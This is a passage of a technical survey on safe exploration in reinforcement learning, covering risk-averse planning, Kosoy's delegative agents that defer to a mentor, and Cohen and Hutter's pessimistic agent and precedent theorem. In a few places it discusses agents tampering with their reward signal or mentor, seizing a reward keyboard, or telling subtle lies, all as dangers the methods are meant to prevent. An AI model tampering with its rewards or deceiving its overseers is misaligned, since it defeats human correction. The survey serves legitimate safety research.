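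*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) handles both kinds of uncertainty by applying CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The adversary can now use its factor of 1/α to make bad models more likely, bad luck within a model more likely, or both. The paper's planner searches a tree in which the agent picks an action, the adversary alters the probabilities, and the next state is drawn at random. Since the adversary has infinitely many possible alterations, the planner uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which one to try next.

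They tested the planner on two tasks. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds, with an unknown chance of winning that is 10/11 on average. In a driving task, the agent receives a reward of 80 for arriving, minus the travel time, and doesn't know how busy each type of road is. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs, with α = 0.2 for the three methods that use CVaR.

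| Method | Betting, worst 20% | Betting, mean | Driving, worst 20% | Driving, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigter and colleagues | 20.1 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR by gradual policy improvement | 19.9 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| CVaR with one average model | 19.3 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Bayes-adaptive planner for the mean | 17.1 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

The improvement in bad driving runs is clear, but the mean falls by almost a quarter. In the worst 20 percent of betting runs, the three methods that use CVaR are within about one standard error of each other, and all three do better than the planner that optimizes the mean.

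In the betting game with α = 0.03, the planner of Rigter and colleagues hardly ever bets and keeps its 10 units, while the method with one average model loses everything in the worst 3 percent of runs. Replacing a distribution over models with its average underestimates the chance of the losing streaks that a cautious agent should worry about. If the chance of winning is exactly 10/11, the probability of four losses in a row is 0.007 percent. Under the actual prior it is 2.7 percent, because the game may be one that the agent nearly always loses.

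The planner must update its beliefs at every branch of the tree, which rules out complicated priors. It builds on the decomposition by Chow and colleagues, and Hau and colleagues list the planner among the methods whose claim to optimality fails.

Even a perfect solution would have two weaknesses. The first is that the agent can be too cautious about small risks. Over a very long run with the slot machine that may break, an agent that maximizes the mean tries the unknown arm despite a 10 percent chance of earning nothing ever again. For an agent that maximizes CVaR with α = 0.2, half of the worst 20 percent of outcomes from trying that arm are 0 and the other half are 0.55 per pull, so the CVaR is 0.275 and the agent stays with the known arm. But it also stays if the chance of breaking is one in a thousand, and gives up an average of 0.65 per pull for a certain 0.55. The second weakness is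 that no amount of risk aversion will make the agent consider a possibility that its prior leaves out. If the prior gives the machine zero probability of breaking, multiplying that probability by 5 still gives zero.

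## Delegating an action unless it is known to be safe

Robust and risk-averse planners choose every action themselves, even when they know little. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) let the learner ask a trainer for help instead. Kosoy later based an agent on this option and proved that the agent can achieve sublinear regret without resets, provided its mentor never enters a trap.

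### Clouse's learner

Clouse's learner keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, its estimate of the reward that will follow. When it asks for help, the trainer names the action that the trainer would take. The learner takes that action and updates its Q-values from the result, as if it had chosen the action itself.

Clouse used two rules for when to ask. One spreads the requests evenly over training, so the learner asks on a fixed percentage of steps. Under the other, it asks when all its options look about equally good:

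max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) < threshold

The gap between the actions' Q-values is a poor measure of the learner's ignorance. In a maze, a wrong step does little harm because the learner can turn around, so the true Q-values are close together almost everywhere and the learner keeps asking about choices that hardly matter. Failing to ask when it should is more dangerous. A rover that has crossed the patch only three times, without sliding, may value crossing at 1 and going around at 0.5, a gap wide enough that it doesn't ask.

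*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) tested Clouse's gap rule on the video game Pac-Man, with a trained program as the teacher and a limit on the amount of advice. The learner improved faster with this rule than with no advice, but it also did so under the opposite rule, asking when the gap was wide, and under a rule of asking in unfamiliar states. The differences between the three rules were not statistically significant, which suggests that a learner's own Q-values are a weak guide to when it needs help.

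The best results came from a teacher that watched every move and stepped in when the learner was about to make a mistake in an important state. After 200 games, this learner averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. Constant watching is demanding for a person, so Amir and colleagues also let the learner decide when to call the teacher and the teacher decide whether to advise. This kept most of the benefit and took less of the teacher's attention. But Pac-Man starts a new game after every death, so the experiments don't show whether any of these rules would keep an agent out of a trap.

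### A mentor who is merely sane

Kosoy calls the setting delegative reinforcement learning. The agent can take an ordinary action or delegate by choosing ⊥, the symbol a KWIK learner uses for "I don't know". If it delegates, a mentor picks an ordinary action, and the environment responds as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees the mentor's action and the new state.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each one pairs an environment model with a policy that the mentor might be following. The agent knows the reward of every state, and it assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

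The mentor doesn't have to be very good. Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that lowers the best value the agent can still achieve in the long run, meaning in the limit as γ approaches 1.
- There is an action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1, and the mentor takes it with a probability greater than ε.

If the rover can't climb out of the gully, staying on the plateau is worth 0.5 in the long run. Crossing once and then acting optimally is worth 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, so a sane mentor never crosses. If the rover can climb out, neither a single slide nor a single detour affects the long-run value, so a mentor who chooses between the two routes by a fair coin toss is ε-sane for any ε below one half.

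An agent that always defers to the coin-tossing mentor is safe but earns only about 0.71 per step, while always crossing would earn 0.91. The agent therefore has to learn when it can act without the mentor.

### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling with a safety check. It has two settings, an interval length L and a threshold η for dropping improbable hypotheses.

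1. Give all N hypotheses equal weight.
2. At the start of each interval of L steps, draw one hypothesis at random according to the weights.
3. At each step, look up the best action in the current state under the drawn hypothesis.
4. Check this action against every hypothesis that still has some weight. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, take it. If there is even one under which the mentor would never take it, delegate.
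5. If the drawn hypothesis has lost all its weight during the interval, take any action that passes the check in step 4. If no action passes, delegate.
6. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action too.
7. Set every weight below η to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to one.

The check in step 4 uses only the agent's hypotheses about the mentor, so the agent can run it without querying the mentor. If an action passes and the true hypothesis is still on the list, the real mentor might take that action. A sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so the action is safe for the agent, even if the agent has never seen anyone take it.

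Step 7 allows the agent to take small risks. Without it, a hypothesis that fits the data badly but isn't ruled out could keep a tiny weight and block a useful action forever.

In Kosoy's pair of trap environments, the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, action a is safe and the mentor always takes it. Under the second, the same is true of b. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, its preferred action fails the check because the mentor would never take that action under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. If the mentor then takes a, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero and only a passes the check, so one delegation is enough.

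The agent takes a little longer with a less helpful mentor. Suppose there are three actions: one leads to a trap, one is harmless but gives no reward, and one gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. The mentor avoids the trap and chooses between the other two actions with equal probability.

The agent begins by delegating. If the mentor takes the action with reward 1, the agent can repeat it from then on. If the mentor takes the harmless action, two hypotheses remain, and they differ on which of the other two actions is the trap. Neither of those actions passes the check, so the agent has to delegate again before it can use the rewarding one. If the mentor's choice has ruled out the hypothesis that the agent drew, the agent repeats the harmless action until the interval ends and then draws again. After two delegations on average, the agent receives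 a reward of 1 per step, twice as much as its mentor.

### Bounds on regret and delegations

An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead about h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. On Kosoy's scale, a regret of 1 means losing everything. Averaged over the hypotheses, the agent's regret is at most a constant times

ηN + τ/L + √( L · ln N / (ηh) ) + ( L · ln N / (η²h) ) · (1/ε + |A|)

where |A| is the number of actions. The term ηN covers the risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis. Each time it drops something, this risk is at most η, and it can do so at most N − 1 times. The number τ measures the cost of mistakes from which the agent can recover. It is zero in the trap pair, where every mistake is fatal. The square root is the cost of following wrong hypotheses while learning, and the last term is the cost of letting a mediocre mentor act.

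To balance the four terms, η should scale as h^(−1/4) and L as h^(1/4). For a horizon of 100 million steps, the threshold η is then around 0.01 and the interval L is around 100 steps, so each term contains a factor of 0.01. Regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). An agent with a horizon 10,000 times longer therefore loses a tenth as much per step and delegates ten times as many actions over the whole run.

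The limit on delegations comes from counting information. Telling N equally likely hypotheses apart takes ln N units of information. Suppose the agent delegates because its preferred action failed the check. Under the drawn hypothesis, the mentor takes that action with a probability above ε, and under other hypotheses with a total weight of at least η, the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor therefore yields at least roughly ηε units on average, and the expected number of delegations is at most about

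ln N / (ηε)

The proof in an earlier post by Kosoy gives an exact expression for the bound on the number of delegations. For ε = 0.1, η = 0.01 and two hypotheses, the bound is about 1,800, excluding runs in which the agent discards the true hypothesis. The agent needed only one delegation in the trap pair, so the bound can be very loose.

The constants are a bigger problem. The guarantee for each single hypothesis is an unspecified constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4) times the factor

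[ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ + 1) ]^(1/4)

The table shows this factor for two actions, ε = 0.1, and τ = 0. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when the horizon is long enough to bring it below 1. The last column gives that horizon if the unspecified constant is 1.

| Hypotheses | Factor | Horizon at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 532 steps |
| 10 | 72 | 28 million steps |
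| 100 | 2,700 | 55 trillion steps |
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 83 quintillion steps |

N is also a count of pairs, each with an environment model and a possible mentor policy, so ten of each can make 100 hypotheses. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible but leaves them for future work.

A small regret doesn't rule out a disaster. A regret of 0.05 could mean that the agent loses 5 percent of its reward in every run, or that it has a 5 percent chance of losing all of it at the start.

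### When only the mentor sees the reward

Unlike the agent above, the agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) can't see its own rewards. Only the mentor can, so the agent has to infer what is good from what the mentor tends to do. The environment need not be an MDP, but the mentor has to meet a stricter standard, which is that the more valuable an action is, the more likely the mentor is to take it. The parameter β, which measures how strongly the mentor favors better actions, has to grow faster than h^(2/3).

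A commenter worked out where this exponent comes from. The agent acts alone when the expected loss is below h^(−1/x)/β, for an x the designer chooses. Over h steps, these losses add up to about h^(1−1/x)/β. The agent delegates on about h^(2/x) steps and loses about 1/β on each, because the mentor isn't perfect, for a total of about h^(2/x)/β. The two totals are equal when x = 3. Both are then about h^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than h^(2/3).

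Another reader asked whether such a mentor would sometimes fall into the trap, since it takes every action with some probability. Kosoy agreed that it could and answered with the three actions from the example above. Leaving out constants, with a horizon of a million steps the mentor may take the trap with a probability of about e^(−10,000), but it only has to take the good action about 1 percent more often than the harmless one. Detecting a preference of 1 percent takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, observations, so the agent delegates about that many times and from then on repeats the action the mentor took most often.

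The reader, still unconvinced, asked whether any chance of entering the trap should make regret grow linearly. Kosoy replied that it does for a fixed policy that runs for longer and longer. If the policy has a probability p of entering the trap, its regret over h steps is at least proportional to ph. But the theorem applies to a different agent policy and mentor policy for each horizon, and p shrinks as the horizon grows.

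This answers the mathematical question, but the assumption is demanding. People may well take more care when more is at stake, but nobody's error rate falls to e^(−10,000).

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) no longer requires the mentor to prefer better actions, as long as it sometimes takes a nearly optimal one. Its condition on traps is stricter than before, since the mentor must never enter one. The agent now has to see the rewards, and total regret grows as h^(3/4), up from h^(2/3). The 2019 paper builds on this version.

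### Mentors who make mistakes

Neither version covers a mentor with a small but constant error rate. Suppose the mentor steps into the trap once in 10,000 delegations on average. An agent that delegates 1,800 times then has about a one in six chance of ending up in it. Longer horizons require more delegations, so this chance approaches one as the horizon grows. An agent that always defers would still do much worse, because it would enter the trap after about 10,000 steps on average.

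A mentor's mistake can also do harm when nothing goes wrong at the time. Suppose the rover has two hypotheses. Under the first, it can climb out of the gully and the mentor may cross the patch. Under the second, the gully has no exit and the mentor never crosses. The gully in fact has no exit, but the mentor carelessly crosses once without sliding. The rover reduces the weight of the second hypothesis to zero, because under it the mentor would never have crossed. It then treats crossing as safe and keeps crossing until it slides into the gully.

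The agent can't correct this error by collecting more data, because it no longer considers the true hypothesis. A list that included careless mentors would prevent this error. But those mentors aren't ε-sane, so the guarantee wouldn't apply, and an action that a careless mentor might take would no longer be known to be safe.

A mentor may also be uncertain about the environment. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if the agent correctly assumes that the mentor's beliefs are well calibrated, it does nearly as well as anyone could with those beliefs. Kosoy considers this arguably the most one can expect. Delegating won't help if two environments look identical until someone takes a fatal action and the mentor can't tell them apart.

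### Trial runs and rescues

The learner in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* asks for trial runs of its own policies, so nobody has to know which actions are good. In Kosoy's pair of environments, a trial of action b would show whether b leads to the trap. In grid worlds with irreversible moves, this learner did better than R-max and UCRL, which both explore optimistically.

The table compares how total regret and the amount of help grow with the horizon h, without constants.

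| Method | Help on request | Total regret | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation, only the mentor sees rewards | Mentor acts | h^(2/3) | h^(2/3) delegations |
| Delegation, agent sees rewards | Mentor acts | h^(3/4) | h^(1/4) delegations |
| Active roll-outs | Trial run of the learner's policy | h^(1/2) | log h trial steps |

The roll-outs have the best rates, although the paper measures "active regret" and covers only some environments with traps. A trial may end in a trap, so the learner needs an accurate simulator or a spare copy of the system to run its trials. Delegation is a better fit for a hospital, which can't copy a patient but may have a surgeon who knows what not to do.

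The agent in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) learns to recognize and avoid irreversible states, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. The paper's example is a robot arm that has pushed an object out of reach. A person can put the object back, so the agent can ask afterwards. Kosoy's agent has to ask before it acts because nobody can get it out of a trap.

### How far the guarantee extends

The theorem applies even when the agent can't undo a move, as in the trap pair, where it can reach the trap from the start but can never return. Michael Cohen objected in a comment on Kosoy's 2017 post that the result seems to apply only to ergodic MDPs, roughly those in which the agent can always get back to where it was. Cohen pointed to a step in the proofs that assumes every state is reachable from the starting state, but this assumption only removes states that the agent could never enter.

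The 2019 bounds do require finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The 2017 post also covers a countably infinite list of hypotheses, for which regret still goes to zero as γ approaches 1, but gives no rate of convergence. Kosoy believed the results would extend to a much larger class of environments than finite MDPs, though not to all environments.

The designer must also choose η and L in advance for one discount factor. An agent designed for a horizon of 10,000 steps would use a threshold of around 0.1, which carries a considerable risk of dropping the true hypothesis. If the agent then had to run for 100 million steps, dropping that hypothesis early could make it lose almost all of the reward.

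The same safety check can protect the agent's sources of information. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if the mentor and the reward signal are no longer reliable there, for instance after the agent has tampered with them. The 2017 post proves a regret bound of the same order under three conditions: the mentor never takes an action that might lead to a corrupt state, a nearly optimal course of action also avoids such states, and the hypotheses agree on the rewards in all other states. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, adds that the general protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

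Kosoy conceded in 2017 that the requirements are unrealistic for people. They also rule out one of the main uses Kosoy had in mind, an AI system that prevents catastrophes, because the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe alone. According to MIRI, a later variant, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, changes the assumptions about the mentor so that the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the mentor couldn't handle alone.

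## A pessimistic Bayesian agent with a mentor

Kosoy's agent works with a finite number of states. But in a complicated world, an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter therefore designed agents for a much broader class of environments, in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened before. In that class, an agent guaranteed to learn the best behavior will also try things that can destroy it.

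### Learning everything means trying everything

Asymptotic optimality only requires an agent to end up making the best of its current situation, even if that situation is a trap. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this requirement is enough to ensure that an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Their theorem states that if an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to cause it.

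If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself. They note that even a pen gives a person that ability.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that the agent has pressed a red button ten times and will never press it again. A second environment could be identical until the eleventh press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it never presses the button again in the second one either. At every step there, it passes up the chance of maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore press the button again. The same argument applies after every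 later press, so the agent presses the button infinitely often. If each press has a one in a thousand chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 4,603 presses is below 1 percent.

The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. Thompson sampling and two agents that explore to gain information, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even without this assumption. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing a great opportunity.

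A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid this outcome by giving up on exploration. In an example by Cohen and colleagues with γ = 0.9, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 1 from some unknown step onward and 0 before that, or always gives 0. The agent starts out 50 percent sure that the second action will always give 0. Trying it at the first step is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent's probability that it will ever give 1 drops to about 1 percent. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even if the action would have started to give 1 at step 200.

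The theorem depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. An agent that can rule out that pressing the red button leads to paradise doesn't have to press it, but it needs a source for that knowledge.

### An agent that leaves exploring to its mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by deferring to a mentor. It keeps one posterior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. When it acts on its own, it maximizes expected reward. It defers with probability

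Σₘ Σₖ [ 1 / (m²(m + 1)) ] · min{ 1, (η/m) · V(m, k) }

Here m is a possible number of steps with the mentor, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and V(m, k) is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor. The designer sets the constant η. Because expectations from earlier steps still count, Mentee has a chance of staying with the mentor long enough to learn things that take several steps to observe.

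Mentee's prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn. For example, an agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses needs 10 bits of information to find the true one. Mentee therefore can't keep expecting to learn a lot, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. By then it accurately predicts what would happen if it followed the mentor's policy. It would switch to that policy if its own were worse, so in the limit its value is at least the mentor's. The result about value requires that the agent's horizon doesn't grow without limit.

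The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and others were traps that gave −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 percent of steps. The comparison is uneven because only Mentee could consult someone who knew where the traps were.

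Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring. Because it maximizes expected reward, over a long enough run it would accept a 10 percent chance of permanently breaking the slot machine. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only the safety of its exploration.

### Planning for the worst of the probable models

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is also cautious when it acts on its own. Like Mentee, it has separate posteriors for the environment and the mentor. The designer chooses its degree of pessimism, β, between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

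1. Rank the environment models by posterior weight, and keep the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds β.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over the models it has kept. Call this value Y.
3. Draw one environment model and one mentor policy at random from the posteriors. Let X be the value of following that policy in that environment.
4. Draw a random positive number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2.
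5. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, defer to the mentor. Otherwise, take the action that the policy from step 2 recommends.
6. Update the weights of the environment models, and after a deferral those of the mentor policies too.

The first two steps amount to robust planning with an uncertainty set that changes as the agent learns. The random number Z can be arbitrarily small, so if the agent's estimate of the mentor's value keeps exceeding Y, even slightly, the agent will eventually defer.

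Suppose the rover has three models of the patch and γ = 0.99. The table gives the value of each route under each model.

| Model | Weight | Always around | Always across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slides | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slides one time in ten, gully has an exit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Slides one time in ten, gully has no exit | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

With β = 0.9, the rover needs to keep only the two most probable models, because their weights add up to 0.95. The worst case for crossing is then 0.91, so the rover crosses. With β = 0.96, it has to keep all three models. The worst case for crossing falls to 0.09, so the rover goes around.

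How often the rover defers depends on what it expects the mentor to do. If it gives equal weight to a mentor who always crosses and one who always goes around, it defers on about 11 percent of steps with β = 0.96 and on 1.6 percent with β = 0.9. It defers more often with the higher β because a more pessimistic rover expects less from acting alone.

The rover also learns from what happens when the mentor acts. If the mentor crosses safely three times, the weight of the model without an exit drops just below 0.04, and the rover with β = 0.96 starts crossing on its own. This is a disaster if the gully really has no exit, and even then, three crossings in a row are safe 73 percent of the time. With β = 0.9999, the rover would keep the model without an exit until it had seen 63 safe crossings, which has a probability of only 0.13 percent if the gully has no exit.

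A mentor who knew that the gully had no exit wouldn't cross. Kosoy's agent would treat that choice as evidence about the gully, but Cohen and Hutter's agent changes the weights of its environment models only in response to observations and rewards. The advantage is that Cohen and Hutter need to assume very little about the mentor, who can follow any policy on the agent's list and doesn't have to be good at the task.

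In Kosoy's pair of trap environments, the agent defers once, as Kosoy's agent does when the mentor knows the environment. If the two models have equal weights and β is at least one half, the agent keeps both. Each action then has a worst-case value of zero, so Y = 0 and the agent defers. The mentor takes the safe action and receives a reward of 1, which rules out the incorrect model.

### Matching the mentor in the limit

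Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists, and that the true rewards are all above some small positive number. The assumption about rewards ensures that the agent doesn't go on deferring forever because Y = 0.

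The proof starts from the fact that a model can keep its weight only if its predictions about the agent's own behavior come true. The models that the agent keeps therefore come to predict correctly what its policy will earn. Suppose that some pair of environment model and mentor policy kept its weight and still predicted a higher reward from the mentor's policy. The agent would keep drawing this pair and deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row, and so would find out what the mentor's policy really earns. Either the pair would lose its weight, or the kept models would come to predict that the mentor's policy earns more and the agent would adopt it.

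Like asymptotic optimality, this result compares values from the agent's current situation, so protection against traps requires a separate theorem.

### The precedent theorem

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, the "Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem", states that if an event E has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. The proof relies on giving the agent a reason to avoid anything new.

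Let μ be the true environment. Let μ_E be a model that copies μ exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

1. The agent's list includes μ_E. Cohen and Hutter put every model up to some limit on computing time and memory on the list, and assume that E is simple enough to check for within that limit. The starting weight of μ_E is therefore some fraction c_E of the starting weight of μ.
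2. As long as E hasn't happened, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations. Bayes' rule changes both weights by the same factor, so μ_E always has c_E times the current weight of μ.
3. If the weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, the agent must keep μ_E, because all the other models together weigh less than β.
4. Under μ_E, an action that causes E earns nothing from then on, so its worst-case value is zero. If some other policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers it. If none does, then Y = 0 and the agent defers. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E itself.
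5. The protection can therefore fail only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c_E or below. Misleading observations can lower the weight of the true model, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/n of its starting value is at most 1/n.

Writing w(μ) for the starting weight of the true environment, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is therefore at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

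The limit in step 5 holds because the expected value of 1/weight never changes, like that of a player's money in a fair game. A player who starts with one dollar has at most a 1/n chance of ever reaching n dollars. The limit can be close to the actual probability, as in the rover example. If the gully has no exit, the true model starts with a weight of 0.05. Under the limit, the chance that this weight ever falls to 0.04 is at most 80 percent, and the three safe crossings that bring it there have a probability of 73 percent.

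The extra models resemble the twins in the dogmatic prior, but here the mentor's actions can refute them. If the mentor causes E and the next reward is above zero, the observation refutes μ_E, and the agent can consider causing E itself.

Some events are unavoidable, such as reaching step 1,000. If the agent keeps the model in which all rewards end at that step, every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent lets the mentor take the step.

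It follows that as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided that a program can check this within the complexity limit. It also follows that causing an unprecedented event probably has no value to the agent as a means to an end, because the worst-case value after it is zero.

Cohen and Hutter suggest, without proof, that pessimism also makes an agent less likely to tamper with its rewards. Suppose a person types the rewards on a keyboard. One model predicts high rewards when the person is satisfied, and another predicts them whenever someone presses the right keys. An agent that maximizes expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values seizing the keyboard at no more than the first model predicts, which is presumably not much.

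### How close to 1 the pessimism must be

Suppose the true environment has a starting weight of 0.01, c_E is 0.001, and the designer wants 99 percent confidence. Then 1 − β must be at most 0.01 · 0.01 · 0.001, so β must be at least 0.9999999. The agent may ignore only models whose combined weight is less than one ten-millionth.

The same β protects against every event whose c_E is at least 0.001, with 99 percent confidence for all of them together, because the proof works for all these events at once unless the true model loses too much weight.

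More complicated events need more pessimism. With a prior like AIXI's, every extra bit in a program halves the program's weight. If it takes 100 extra bits to describe E, then c_E is about 10⁻³⁰ and β must have 34 nines after the decimal point. Cohen and Hutter think the small weight of the true environment is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor can act for the first N steps and the agent can then use the resulting posterior as its new prior. The true environment may have a much larger weight in that new prior.

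However, this doesn't raise c_E. As step 2 of the proof shows, the ratio between the two weights stays the same until E happens, no matter how long the mentor acts. Even if the weight of the true environment rose almost to 1, the first example would still require a β of about 0.99999.

The theorem also covers only the step at which E happens. Cohen notes in an online post about Cohen and Hutter's paper that an action that makes E likely later is a different event, which may be too complex for the agent's list. The post gives "everyone is probably about to be dead" as an event the theorem can cover. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on how hard this event is to compute, but it must be computable from the agent's record of actions and observations.

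### An agent that outgrows its mentor's coin

An agent can remain distinguishable from its mentor however close β is to 1. Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample in which the agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75 per step. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, with probability 1.

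The agent's value must eventually get arbitrarily close to 0.75 at every step, including steps where it chooses tails. But starting with tails and then alternating is worth only 0.737 when γ = 0.9, because the better reward in each pair comes second and is discounted more. So after choosing tails, the agent must soon have a stretch in which it chooses heads more often than tails.

Suppose an observer is trying to work out whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would be very unlikely ever to become 99 percent sure of a bias. With the agent, the observer is certain to become that sure at some point if the hypothesized bias is small enough.

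This is consistent with the precedent theorem. The observer's becoming sure is also an event that has never happened, but the theorem allows the mentor to cause it. The agent will bring the count close to the limit. With β close enough to 1, the decisive heads will then probably come from the mentor's coin during a deferral, not from the agent's own choice. To rely on the theorem, the designer has to trust the mentor even in situations that the mentor alone would never have reached.

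The example also shows why one might prefer this agent to one that imitates the mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with β = 0.99 to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99 percent certain. They think people very often miss such patterns, so the agent could outperform a human mentor, but they have no general theorem showing this. Imitation also has safety problems, which *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) analyzes.

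### Objections and replies

The agent can only be run with very simple lists of models. To estimate values to within 0.01 with γ = 0.9, the published algorithm searches 44 steps ahead. With only two actions and two possible observations, that means about 3 · 10²⁶ possible futures for every decision. The algorithm also takes a new minimum over the models at each step, whereas the definition fixes one model for the whole future. As with the rover's two patches and the wind, this can make the agent more pessimistic than the definition requires.

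Cohen and Hutter reply that better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning would make their agent more practical too. Cohen's (2023) thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, develops one such shortcut for Gaussian processes, a standard way to predict a quantity and estimate the prediction's uncertainty. Gaussian processes normally take time that grows with the cube of the amount of data, but the thesis gives a version whose time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. This is a useful component, but it is still far from a posterior over whole environments.

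In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes an approximation that uses two learning systems. An adversary learns a model of the world that must explain the data almost as well as the best model, but otherwise predicts rewards as low as possible. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. If lying always led to low rewards in the training data, the adversary can predict low rewards even for subtle lies that no person would catch. The agent can try such lies in the model and learn to avoid them. The post reports no experiments, and the precedent theorem wouldn't apply to this approximation unless the adversary reliably found the models that matter.

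The guarantees also depend on realizability, meaning that the true environment is on the agent's list. A very long list makes this assumption fairly mild, but the longer the list, the smaller the true environment's starting weight tends to be, and the closer β has to be to 1.

The performance results apply only in the limit. The theorem shows that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but not how fast. If it falls as 1/t, the agent defers about 14 times in a million steps, and if it falls as 1/√t, about 2,000 times. Cohen and Hutter write that no finite performance bounds are known for environments this general, except bounds on prediction errors, and that traps make regret bounds impossible. Kosoy could prove finite bounds by assuming a finite list of hypotheses and a mentor who avoids traps.

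There may be no β that is both safe and useful. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post about Cohen and Hutter's paper, doubted that a method with no information about what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. He pointed out that the agent may end up always deferring if β is high enough. The probability of deferring goes to zero for every β below 1, so the agent can't defer forever, but without a rate for this decline, it could defer for longer than anyone would wait. Cohen concedes in his post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than people.

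Pessimism also prevents good events that have never happened before. A reader of the post about Cohen and Hutter's agent called it an odd sort of conservative, because it won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If a fire threatened the plateau and the only escape were a route that nobody had ever taken, a very pessimistic rover wouldn't take it on its own. It could defer to the mentor, but if Z is uniform between 0 and 2, it would defer on at most half of the steps unless Y = 0.

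*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests ways to reduce these drawbacks. The agent can learn from more mentor data that certain actions are harmless. The designer can make the agent pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about the rest, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would make the agent more useful, but the designer would have to name the dangers in advance, which the precedent theorem was meant to make unnecessary. The post adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism fails gracefully. This is true when doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a rover in the path of a fire.

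## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Kosoy's bounds apply only to finitely many states, and Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit. Plaut and colleagues' agent measures how far its current state is from the states it has already asked about, and asks for help again if the distance is too large. It does not use a posterior over environments.

### When no state comes back

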